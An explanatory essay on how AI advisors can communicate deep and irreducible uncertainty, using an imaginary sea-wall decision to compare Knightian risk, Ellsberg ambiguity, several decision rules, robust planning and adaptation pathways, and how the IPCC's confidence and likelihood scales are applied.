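# How AI advisors should tell decision makers about deep and irreducible uncertainty

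## What deep and irreducible uncertainty are, and what an advisor must convey

Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of a situation, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. It is irreducible when no further evidence available before the decision could remove it. Economists, engineers and climate scientists have worked on both kinds for decades, mostly with human experts in mind. The same problems now arise with AI advisors, which are AI systems, usually language models, whose answers people use to make decisions.

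Suppose a town council asks an AI advisor how high to build a sea wall that should last until 2100. The advisor can use tide-gauge records and published projections of sea-level rise, but these can't settle the height, which depends on how often storms will push the sea up, how fast the Antarctic ice will melt, how much greenhouse gas the world will emit, and what the townspeople would give up to avoid flooding. The council is uncertain about each of these in a different way, and a single figure such as "3.2 metres" hides those differences.

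### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The storms come closest to what the economist Frank Knight called risk. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used that word for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is too close to unique to be grouped with others. People can learn the odds by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from records, as with fire insurance. Knight observed that nobody can say which house will burn, but an insurer that covers enough houses can turn the losses into a fixed cost. A town with a long tide record is in roughly the same position as the insurer, so long as future storms behave like past ones.

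No comparable record exists for the ice. Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground below sea level. Floating ice shelves hold it in place, and warming can destroy them. John Mercer warned of this in 1978 and added that nobody could tell whether the models of the day were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Researchers now have several probability distributions for sea level in 2100. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) show in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* that these distributions differ according to how each treats the ice. Some are based on ice-sheet models, one allows for the collapse of tall ice cliffs, and another draws on expert judgement.

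Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The term comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who defined it in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) as a quality of a person's information that depends on its "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'". More information does not always reduce ambiguity, because many conflicting studies can leave a reader less sure of the odds than a few that agree. Coin flips and roulette have almost no ambiguity. Ellsberg expected it wherever evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and gave as examples the results of research and development and the performance of a new president.

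Deep uncertainty is broader than ambiguity. The definition at the start of this section follows *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy from the research organisation RAND. The first two parts of the definition, about models and probabilities, describe high ambiguity, but the third concerns values. Even if every expert agreed on the odds of a flood, the council would still face deep uncertainty if homeowners and hoteliers disagreed about what the beach is worth. Kopp and colleagues add that ambiguity comes in degrees, whereas "deep" suggests a threshold.

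An advisor that takes these words from its sources may use them in conflicting senses. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for probabilities that are unknown but in principle knowable, and "uncertainty" for matters that are neither known nor knowable. Under that definition, further study can always reduce ambiguity. Ellsberg's definition does not imply this, and this report uses "ambiguity" in Ellsberg's sense from here on.

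Some analysts doubt that the extra categories are needed. *Deep Uncertainty*, a short note on the dispute from Experts in Uncertainty, reports that many consider subjective probability sufficient when backed by checks on how much the answer changes with the assumptions. Kenneth Arrow complained in 1951 that Knight's uncertainties behaved much like ordinary probabilities. Knight himself conceded that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated case. This is a large concession, since the town will build only one wall, but it applies only to someone who must act at once on what is already in hand. A council can often wait, pay for a survey, or build in stages. To choose among these options, it needs to know both the probability and how much evidence supports it.

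### Why "deep" does not mean "irreducible"

Deep uncertainty and irreducible uncertainty are separate properties, but writers on planning often treat them as the same, understandably, since many hard planning problems have both. Kwakkel, for example, asks in *Managing deep uncertainty* how decision makers can deal with "irreducible, or deep, uncertainty". *Defining uncertainty*, an attempt to merge the existing typologies into one, treats the level of uncertainty and its nature as different dimensions, so neither determines the other.

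The uncertainty about a fair coin toss is irreducible but not deep. Nobody can find out before the toss how the coin will land, but everyone agrees on the model and on the probability of one half. The ice sheet's behaviour is deeply uncertain, but radar surveys, ocean measurements and better models may remove part of that uncertainty, though it is hard to say how much. Projections have not converged after more than four decades of work since Mercer's warning, and research sometimes widens a range by revealing a process that nobody had modelled.

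Uncertainty about the world's emissions in the 2080s is both deep and irreducible. Lempert and colleagues note that people living in the long-term future will shape it by their own decisions. No study the council could commission this year will reveal those decisions.

Engineers and statisticians have two older terms for part of this. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world, such as the height of next winter's worst surge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, such as the unmapped shape of the seabed beneath an ice shelf. According to the textbook rule, study can reduce only the epistemic kind.

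The rule is less firm than it looks. Knight pointed out in 1921 that if nature is uniform, "dice made alike and thrown alike will fall alike", so the chance in a throw is only ignorance of how the hand moved. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argue in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that the label therefore depends on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two also mix within a single quantity. Wind is random, but an engineer learns the pattern of its randomness from a limited record, so the estimated pattern is itself partly a guess that more data would improve. Likewise, fifty years of tide readings give plenty of information about ordinary storms but very little about the worst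 one in five hundred years.

The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), written to advise the US Environmental Protection Agency, says that natural variability and gaps in models can both involve deep uncertainty. Knowing which of the two a problem involves therefore doesn't settle whether its uncertainty is deep.

A council needs to know whether anyone could learn more before it signs the contract, which matters more to it than whether the uncertainty is irreducible in principle. The answer depends on the date as much as on the subject. Uncertainty about the ice is irreducible if the wall must go up this year, but some of it could be reduced if construction can wait until 2040.

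### Three meanings of "I don't know"

When an AI advisor answers "I don't know", the words can describe three situations.

An AI advisor may lack a fact that other people have. Knight described two men in front of an urn of red and black balls. One knows only that both colours are present, and the other knows that there are three red balls for each black one. The first man's ignorance is a fact about him, not the urn, and he can end it by asking the second. An AI advisor is like the first man when it has no record of the height of the present wall, or of planning guidance issued after its training. The right next step is easy, whether that is looking the fact up, ringing the county engineer, or giving the advisor the missing document.

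Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, such as how fast warm water is melting a particular ice shelf. Asking more people will not help, but research might, and the council has to judge whether to wait for it. A note from the Australian National University (2009) describes "value of information" methods, which weigh the gain from further analysis against the drawbacks of delay. There is no gain if no possible result would change the plan, as when the council would build to the same height whether the shelf is melting quickly or slowly. The note recommends asking which uncertainties are critical to the choice and how far research could reduce them, because without such priorities the search for certainty becomes "a limitless track of unending work".

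Some uncertainty cannot be resolved before the decision. Nobody can know now how bad the worst storm of the 2060s will be, or what emissions will be in the 2080s. Waiting for an answer only leaves a coastal town exposed for longer, so working on the plan is more useful than working on the forecast. Where experts agree on the odds, as they roughly do for ordinary storms, the town can insure itself or build to a chosen level of risk. Where they don't, the Institute of Medicine recommends working through scenarios and looking for options with acceptable results in all of them, including the pessimistic ones. For coasts, Kopp and colleagues describe plans that begin with steps the town is unlikely to regret and set out in advance what to do as the sea nears certain thresholds. For example, the town could build a wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one later.

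The council can make a bad decision if it misjudges why the model doesn't know something. It may treat a gap in the model's own information as a limit of science, and pay for a wall that can be raised later when one telephone call would have settled the matter. Or it may keep commissioning studies until the storm arrives because it thinks something unknowable can still be found out. If the model says only "I don't know", the council can't tell which mistake it is about to make.

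Experts disagree about how far to press such distinctions. The risk analyst Vicki Bier, cited by the Institute of Medicine, argues that a decision maker who can see how much of the uncertainty is reducible can judge whether research is worth waiting for. The Institute also cites Morgan and Henrion, who object that in most instances separating the kinds makes the analysis overly complicated and confusing. According to a nuclear-safety report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), some analysts consider the label unimportant if changing it would not alter what a decision maker learns from the study.

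That test suits an AI advisor well. The council needs to hear who could supply the missing knowledge, by when, and whether the answer could change the height of the wall. An advisor can explain those three points in two or three sentences, without the words "aleatory" and "epistemic", and they serve most of the purpose of the distinctions.

### Probability, its support, and calibration

An advisor who gives a first-order probability should also convey the second-order uncertainty. A first-order probability is the chance of an event, such as a 10 percent chance that the sea rises by more than a metre by 2100. Second-order uncertainty is how firmly the evidence supports that figure. Ellsberg quotes Knight on the need for two separate judgements, "the formation of an estimate and the estimation of its value".

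Ellsberg's two urns show the difference between deep and irreducible uncertainty. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, counted in front of the player. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player with no reason to favour either colour may put the chance of drawing red at 50 percent for both. Suppose the player then draws ten balls from each urn, putting each one back, and nine of the ten are red both times. For the counted urn the estimate stays at 50 percent, because the player knows the contents and the run was luck. For the other urn it rises to about 83 percent, if the player began by treating every mixture as equally likely. Both estimates started at 50 percent, but evidence could change only the second. An advisor that reports only "50 percent" for both omits this difference, which a council needs to know to decide whether to look further.

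An advisor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements turn out true. If it is 70 percent confident in each of 100 statements, about 70 of them should be true. (Work on AI also uses "trust calibration" for a different thing, a match between a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness.) A calibrated advisor can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

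Checking calibration takes many cases. Even if an advisor's 70 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated, five or fewer out of ten will come true about 15 percent of the time, by chance. Calibration is even harder to check for rare events. The chance of a century without a flood is 37 percent if the yearly chance of a flood is 1 percent, and 13 percent if it is 2 percent. A hundred years without a flood would therefore not show which yearly figure was right.

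A forecast of an event that happens only once can hardly be checked against the outcome. If the advisor gives a 10 percent chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre by 2100, and it then rises by 1.2 metres, the forecast may have been poor, or the one-in-ten case may have happened. Benk and Sokol similarly object that research on trust in AI assumes someone can tell whether the AI's output was correct, when for most ill-defined decisions nobody can.

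Knight suggested a partial way round this. Even when events are too dissimilar to group, an observer can group one person's judgements, because their quality is fairly stable. The same reasoning lets a tester score an AI model over thousands of unrelated questions. Knight thought the method worked only "within narrow limits". A good score on questions with known answers, or on events a few weeks away, is weak evidence that an AI model can judge the state of Antarctic ice in 2100, because the difficulty there lies in the scientific models, not in recalling facts.

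The council could instead watch how the projections for the next twenty years turn out, but the forecasts it can check in time are largely the ones on which the models already agree. Kopp and colleagues find less ambiguity in projections a few decades ahead than in those for the distant future.

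## What decision theory says a single probability leaves out

A council can work out how much its choice of wall depends on a forecast for 2100, even if it can't check the forecast. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to do this and disagree about whether a single probability is enough.

The case for a single probability rests largely on axioms for consistent choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. He proved that anyone who follows them acts as though they had given every event a probability and then chosen the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by probability. The axiom that matters most here is the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them.

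### Ellsberg's bets

Ellsberg used his two urns, the counted one and the unknown one, to test whether people follow these axioms. He asked them to imagine a $100 prize for drawing a red ball and to say which urn they would rather draw from, then asked the same about black. Most preferred the counted urn both times, and no probability can explain that. Someone with those preferences must think that red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn, but the two chances have to add up to one.

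A second problem tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, since the chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Ellsberg then changed both bets so that yellow also wins. Now most people prefer "black or yellow", with a chance of exactly two thirds, to "red or yellow". Yellow pays the same in both new bets, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who preferred red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

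Ellsberg gathered these answers under "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and several came from leading theorists. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, violated the axioms and stood by their choices after thinking it over. Many people still preferred the counted urn when it held only 49 winning balls in 100, so they would accept a slightly lower chance of winning to know the odds.

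Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and researchers have since measured it in officials as well as students. Experiments have mostly confirmed it for bets where people can win money. When people stand to lose money, some experiments find that they prefer the unknown odds. Decisions about sea walls mostly concern losses, so an advisor shouldn't assume that a council shares the preference of Ellsberg's majority.

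The bets show that the evidence behind a probability can change what reasonable people choose, though they don't settle whether people are right to dislike ambiguity.

### One sea wall under several rules

Suppose the council can build a low wall for 10 million or a high wall for 30 million. If severe sea-level rise comes, the sea will do 200 million of damage behind the low wall and none behind the high one. Model A gives severe rise a probability of 0.02, and model B gives it 0.15. (All the figures are imaginary.)

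If the probability of severe rise is *p*, the low wall's expected cost is 10 + 200*p*, and the high wall's is 30 regardless of *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.10, the break-even probability. The two models' probabilities fall on opposite sides of it, since the low wall's expected cost is 14 if model A is right and 40 if model B is.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each million lost matters as much to the council as any other. Let C(*a*, *m*) be the expected cost of wall *a* if model *m* is right. A council that follows Savage gives each model a weight w(*m*) and picks the wall with the lowest average:

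minimise Σ w(*m*) × C(*a*, *m*)

Weighting the models equally gives a single probability of 0.085. The low wall then costs 27 on average and the high wall 30, so the council builds the low wall. It would switch to the high wall only if it gave model B more than about 62 percent of the weight.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a person who has too little information to settle on one probability distribution. Such a person keeps a whole set of distributions and values each option by its expected utility under the least favourable one. The best option is the one with the highest minimum, hence "maxmin". In terms of costs, the rule is:

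minimise the largest C(*a*, *m*) over all models *m*

The low wall's worst figure is 40 and the high wall's is 30, so the council builds the high wall. This calculation does not use the weights. The same rule explains Ellsberg's bets. If the unknown urn might hold no red balls, or no black ones, the lowest chance of winning is zero for either colour, compared with 50 percent for the counted urn.

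Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. One axiom, about hedging, requires a person who is indifferent between two bets to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. A player who tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black in the unknown urn wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler also weaken Savage's sure-thing principle so that it applies only when the common element is a guaranteed result.

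Ellsberg thought that a person who looked only at the worst case would be throwing evidence away. He proposed a compromise, with a number ρ between 0 and 1 for the person's confidence in the averaged estimate:

minimise ρ × (average cost) + (1 − ρ) × (worst expected cost)

For the low wall this comes to 27ρ + 40(1 − ρ), which equals the high wall's 30 when ρ is about 0.77. A council more confident than that in the 8.5 percent figure builds the low wall, and a less confident one builds the high wall. The choice therefore depends on second-order uncertainty.

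The smooth ambiguity model, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keeps the weights but passes each model's result through an increasing function φ before averaging:

maximise Σ w(*m*) × φ(−C(*a*, *m*))

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ curves so that bad results count for more than their share, the council is ambiguity averse. A council that squares each expected cost before averaging is almost indifferent, because the averages are 898 for the low wall and 900 for the high one. A council that cubes them clearly prefers the high wall. As φ curves more sharply, the rule approaches maxmin. The rule separates the ambiguity from the council's attitude to it, so an advisor can report how far the models disagree and leave the choice of curve to the council.

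Savage also discussed a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a wall costs and what the best available wall would have cost if the same model were right:

minimise the largest value of [C(*a*, *m*) − lowest C(*b*, *m*) over all walls *b*]

The high wall's expected cost is 16 more than the low wall's if model A is right and 10 less if model B is right. The low wall's maximum regret is therefore 10 and the high wall's is 16, so the council builds the low wall. This result depends on comparing expected costs under each model. If the council compared final outcomes instead, the low wall's regret would be 180 if severe rise occurred, the high wall's would be 20 if it didn't, and the council would build the high wall.

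### A wall the council can raise later

Suppose an engineer offers the council a third option, an extendable wall for 15 million. Raising it later would cost another 18 million, which the council would spend only if it saw signs of severe rise. If the warning always comes in time, the expected cost is 15 + 18*p* million.

| Wall | Expected cost, model A | Expected cost, model B | Average, equal weights | Worst expected cost | Largest regret |
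|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 40 | 27 | 40 | 22.3 |
| High | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| Extendable | 15.4 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 1.4 |

The extendable wall is the best choice under averaging, maxmin and minimax regret. It is cheaper on average than either of the others for any probability of severe rise between about 0.03 and 0.83. The council no longer has to decide whether that probability is above or below 0.10, which it couldn't determine from the models.

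But if the warning comes too late, the town has paid 15 million for the wall and still suffers 200 million of damage. Suppose the probability of a timely warning, given that severe rise is coming, is the same under both models. The extendable wall still ranks first under minimax regret if that probability is above about 0.18, under averaging if it is above 0.32, and under maxmin if it is above 0.55. How much warning there would be from the ice is itself deeply uncertain, so an advisor that recommends the extendable wall should be as frank about that uncertainty as about the uncertainty in sea level.

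The table also shows that adding an option can reverse how minimax regret ranks two others. With only the low and high walls on offer, the rule ranked low above high. Adding the extendable wall puts high above low, although neither of those walls has changed. Ellsberg noted that regret-based choices violate Savage's requirement of a single complete ranking of options. An advisor that reasons from regret therefore needs to be sure that the list includes every serious option.

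### What the council needs besides the average

Suppose two towns are both told that the chance of severe rise is 8.5 percent, but the models give 8 and 9 percent for the first town and 2 and 15 percent for the second. If the only options are the low and high walls, all three rules favor the low wall in the first town. In the second town the rules conflict, and an extendable wall or further study may be worth paying for. A council needs the range of model estimates to know which of these situations it is in.

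The break-even probability depends on what the walls cost and what the town would lose. No climate model contains this information, and the council knows more about it than any glaciologist. If residents value what lies behind the wall at 300 million instead of 200 million, the break-even probability falls from 0.10 to about 0.067. The averaged estimate of 0.085 is then above it, so even a council that simply averages the estimates should build the high wall. Hoteliers and homeowners who disagree about the beach can each calculate their own break-even probability and see whether their disagreement changes the decision.

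A signpost is an observation that the council agrees in advance should lead it to change its plan. For the extendable wall, it might be a certain reading on the tide gauge. The council can't tell from an average what to watch for or when to act on it.

An AI advisor could tell the council all of this in four sentences. Estimates from the models range from a 2 to a 15 percent chance of severe rise, and nobody can yet say which is right. The high wall is worth its price only if the chance is above 10 percent. If the town builds a wall that it can raise later, it doesn't have to decide now whether the chance is that high. This plan works only if the town starts raising the wall as soon as the tide gauge reaches the agreed mark.

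The advisor should describe the uncertainty of every option, including the familiar ones. Ellsberg pointed out that his rule tends to favour present practice over innovation, because people feel they know the odds of what they already do. He added that this confidence may be "self-deceptive". If a council hears at length what might go wrong with the new wall, and nothing about the old one, it may keep the old one for that reason alone.

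### Robust decision making and adaptation pathways

Real coastal plans involve far more than two models and three walls. Kopp and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis assumes a single well-defined probability distribution, so it works poorly when a decision is sensitive to ambiguous figures. For such cases, they suggest robust methods, which start with the decision and bring in probabilities late.

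Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making in the same work that produced the definition of deep uncertainty. Lempert (2025), one of the method's founders, warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" on problems such as climate change. To use the method, the council, residents and analysts first list their goals, what they could build, what they don't know, and how these affect one another. The analysts turn the list into a computer model. They then test every option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, varying how much ice melts, the damage and the building costs, without first deciding how probable each future is.

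The analysts then search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. In the simple example, the low wall costs more than the high one when the probability of severe rise multiplied by the damage exceeds 20 million. The extendable wall fails when the sea rises faster than builders can work. The analysts use these weak points to improve the plans, for example by buying land behind the wall early or ordering materials in advance, and then test the new versions. The council can wait until this stage to judge whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to matter. It wants a robust plan, which does well against its rivals across many futures even if it isn't the best in each. The extendable wall is robust in this sense because it costs only 1.4 million more than the best choice if model A is right.

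AI advisors can already help with the first step. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turn plain-language descriptions of two planning problems, a polluted lake and an electricity market, into working Python models, and got acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction. This is weak evidence, because there were only two cases, one of them a standard exercise with published code, and the experiment did not test whether anyone went on to make better decisions. But the first step is a good place for help, because Benk and Sokol argue that the difficulty of open-ended decisions lies mostly in working out the goals and alternatives. The sea wall example supports this. On the averaged estimate, choosing correctly between the low and high walls saves 3 million, and thinking of the extendable wall saves a further 10.5 million.

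Adaptation pathways put more weight on timing. In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (2024), Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues trace the method partly to the Netherlands, where a new set of climate scenarios had forced planners to update their plans. The planners wanted plans that would still work when the next set came out, so they began to ask under what conditions a town would need new measures, without fixing a date. If a wall is adequate up to half a metre of sea-level rise, that is true in every scenario, and the scenarios differ only on when the sea will reach that level.

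A town using the method first finds the level at which its present defences would no longer be good enough. It then lists measures that could take over, such as a higher wall or moving houses inland, and estimates how much rise each could cope with. Planners combine these measures into alternative sequences and mark which early steps would rule out later ones. For example, houses built against the wall may leave no room to widen it. The town chooses a first step that keeps good sequences available, agrees on its signposts, and monitors them.

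The trigger has to allow for building time. Suppose the wall is adequate up to 50 centimetres of rise and raising it takes ten years. If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, the council must decide by the time the rise reaches 40 centimetres, or 30 if the rate might double. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), a review of ten years of practice in New Zealand, also stresses choosing between pathways early enough to carry out the measures.

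Haasnoot and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the pathways approach, reviewed 238 papers and found that it is moving from theory into practice. They judged its contribution to decisions mostly from their own experience and from planning documents. Their review is therefore good evidence that planners find pathways usable, but much weaker evidence that towns with pathways end up safer or spend less. They also list long-term funding among the unsolved problems, which matters because a signpost agreed today is of little use if the council has no money to act on it in 2055.

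### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that probabilities can and should express every kind of uncertainty, and many of them think the advisor should give its best one. The council has to build something, and its choice implies a judgement about how likely severe rise is. If the only options are the two fixed walls, building the low one to save money makes sense only if that chance is below 10 percent. An advisor that answers "between 2 and 15 percent" and stops there leaves this judgement to people who know less about ice than it does. The range also hides judgements, because someone decided to include model B and leave out a model giving 40 percent. Under maxmin, including model B would be enough to require the high wall, even if 99 experts in 100 thought the model was wrong.

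Ellsberg anticipated that a Bayesian would accuse the cautious person of "double-counting" the worst possibilities, since the average already gives them their proper weight. The Bayesian can also point out that choosing the extendable wall requires no special rule, because plain averaging leads to the same choice.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept absurd ones, such as letting money already spent affect a decision, or avoiding free information. The three-colour urn can lead a player to avoid free information. Suppose a player wins if the ball is yellow, and otherwise wins only by naming the right colour, red or black. Before the draw, a maxmin player plans to name black, because "black or yellow" has a chance of exactly two thirds. Then someone reveals that the ball is not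 yellow. If the player updates every possible mixture in the usual way, the chance of red is now at least one third, but the chance of black could be zero, so the player switches to red. A player who foresees this switch would pay not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's subjects made a mistake. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged it, and people carry that sensible suspicion into experiments where the bets aren't rigged.

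Defenders of ambiguity reply by asking where the single probability would come from. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The estimates of his chance of developing the disease within ten years ranged from 25 to 53 percent. Savage's axioms require this man to have a probability but don't determine which one. Gilboa and Marinacci ask whether it is rational for him to base a weighty decision on a probability he picked arbitrarily. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes a belief reasonable. Benk and Sokol recall that Savage himself thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory where people cannot list the possible states of the world and their consequences.

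The problem with free information is a serious objection to maxmin as a general rule. It matters less for what an advisor should report, because a council can look at a range without adopting maxmin. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique also doesn't cover minimax regret. And the problem doesn't arise with the extendable wall, since a council that has a reliable warning will want to spend 18 million to prevent 200 million of damage under any of the rules.

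A Bayesian council also needs more than the average probability when it decides whether to wait. Suppose it must choose between the two fixed walls but could first run a study to find out which model is right. It would build the low wall under model A, at an expected cost of 14 million, and the high wall under model B, at a cost of 30 million. With equal weights on the models, the expected cost is 22 million with the study and 27 million without it, so the study is worth up to 5 million. If both models had given 8.5 percent, the average would be the same but the study would be worth nothing. If the council can also choose the extendable wall, the study is worth less than 0.7 million, and the council may as well start building.

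The objection therefore holds against an advisor that gives a range but withholds its best estimate, though it has little force if the advisor gives both and explains that the 8.5 percent figure assumes the two models deserve equal weight.

Both sides of this dispute assume that the council understands the message as the advisor meant it. But a councillor who hears "between 2 and 15 percent" may remember only the 15, or decide that the advisor is incompetent. The axioms describe how a person should choose once they have the information, so experiments are needed to find out how readers interpret the words.

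## How the IPCC states uncertainty, and what planners made of it

Coastal planners have worked for decades from official statements about future sea levels, which nobody can predict exactly. Many of these statements come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 member governments. Volunteer scientists write its reports, and government delegates then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Planners' documents show how they interpreted the IPCC's statements when deciding how to protect particular coasts.

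### The 2010 guidance note

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts, and ways to limit warming. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's book on the IPCC, traces attempts to make the groups describe uncertainty in the same way. Only the physical scientists used formal terms in the 1990 report, and the groups still followed different standards in 2007. An outside review recommended a common standard in 2010. Later that year, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out one system for all authors.

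Under this system, authors judge how well they know something separately from how probable it is. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence should rise with both ratings, but there is no formula for combining them, so two teams could start from medium evidence and high agreement and reasonably choose different levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading a confidence level as a probability.

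Probabilities have their own scale. Authors may take them from statistics, from models or from the judgement of experts.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A planner who reads "likely" can rule out a chance of 50 percent but not one of 99 percent. If authors know enough to give a probability range, such as 90 to 95 percent, they should give that and leave out the word.

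IPCC authors must not call an outcome "about as likely as not" because they know nothing about it. That would make Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mix of balls look as well understood as his urn with a known mix. They should instead report the state of the evidence and agreement. Here the IPCC sides with Ellsberg against the Bayesians who would report only the probability.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also set out how much authors may state at each level of knowledge.

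| What authors know about a quantity | What they should state |
|---|---|
| It is ambiguous, or nobody understands or can measure the processes well | Evidence and agreement only, with no confidence level, and an explanation of what governs it |
| Its direction but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| Its order of magnitude | The same, with the assumptions behind the estimate |
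| A range | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability | A likelihood, in which they should have high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, again with high or very high confidence |

A likelihood given without a confidence rating implies at least high confidence, because authors may leave the rating out in that case. A reader who doesn't know this rule will miss the implied confidence.

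For the council's sea wall, ordinary storms belong near the bottom of the table and the Antarctic ice near the top. The value of the beach doesn't belong in the table, because the scales cover only models and probabilities. An AI advisor could still usefully work through the rows in order. Before it picks a number, it should check whether the evidence supports one, or only a range or a direction.

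Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to keep a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each judgement. Authors should write down their own estimates before they meet, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to describe outcomes that would do great damage, even if they are improbable.

### How authors use the scales

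IPCC authors do not apply these rules consistently. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts working on the Sixth Assessment in 2018. About 180 to 250 people answered each main question. Of the physical scientists, 87 percent knew the guidance well, compared with 64 percent of the social scientists and engineers, though only 16 physical scientists answered.

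The experts saw pairs of ratings, such as robust evidence with medium agreement, and for each pair either chose a confidence level or declined to state one. The guidance requires them to decline when evidence is weak and agreement is low, but only 12 percent did so, and the others assigned a level.

Kause and colleagues then asked the experts, who choose the words used in the reports, which numerical range best represented pairs of terms. For "likely" with "high confidence", half of the answers fell inside the official range of 66 to 100 percent. For "likely" with "medium confidence", only 18 percent did. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42 and 20 percent. Answers moved towards 50 percent when the stated confidence was lower, so the experts were letting the confidence term change the meaning of the likelihood term. They gave their own best judgement and were not reciting the official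 table, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that they had forgotten it.

Some authors regard the two scales as interchangeable, according to interviews that Kause and colleagues cite. Others use confidence to rate the quality of the models behind a likelihood. The paper *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* describes this confusion as a persistent problem for authors and readers. Some social scientists object to using the scales at all, and one asked Kause and colleagues, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

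Findings also drop out between the chapters and the summaries. The IPCC published three special reports in 2018 and 2019, on warming of 1.5 °C, on land, and on the oceans and ice. In their summaries, 79 to 98 percent of the uncertainty terms were confidence levels. Ratings of evidence and agreement, which were common in the chapters, had almost disappeared, and so had findings of low confidence. Authors explained in interviews that space was short, and that governments could fairly ask why they should read about things the authors didn't know. A council that reads only the summary may never learn that a gap exists, and an AI advisor that relies on the summaries would pass on the omission.

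Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the 2013 report on physical science. In its summary, 59 percent of the confidence levels were low or medium, and 58 percent of the likelihood terms were only "likely" or "unlikely". They call this tone "remarkably conservative" given the overwhelming scientific agreement that people are changing the climate. The count is sound, but it can't show that the report's wording was too cautious. A report mostly about open questions should contain many middling ratings, and the guidance allows authors to state overwhelming findings as plain facts without a rating, so the count leaves out some of the best-established science.

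Governments argue over the ratings as well. At the 2021 approval session, Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on warming, and repeatedly asked for calibrated terms or numbers. Germany's delegates argued several times that statements of fact needed no rating. *Uncertainty* presents the Saudi interventions as attempts to slow the meeting and raise doubts. That is one observer's reading of their motives, but the exchange shows that a summary's wording is partly negotiated.

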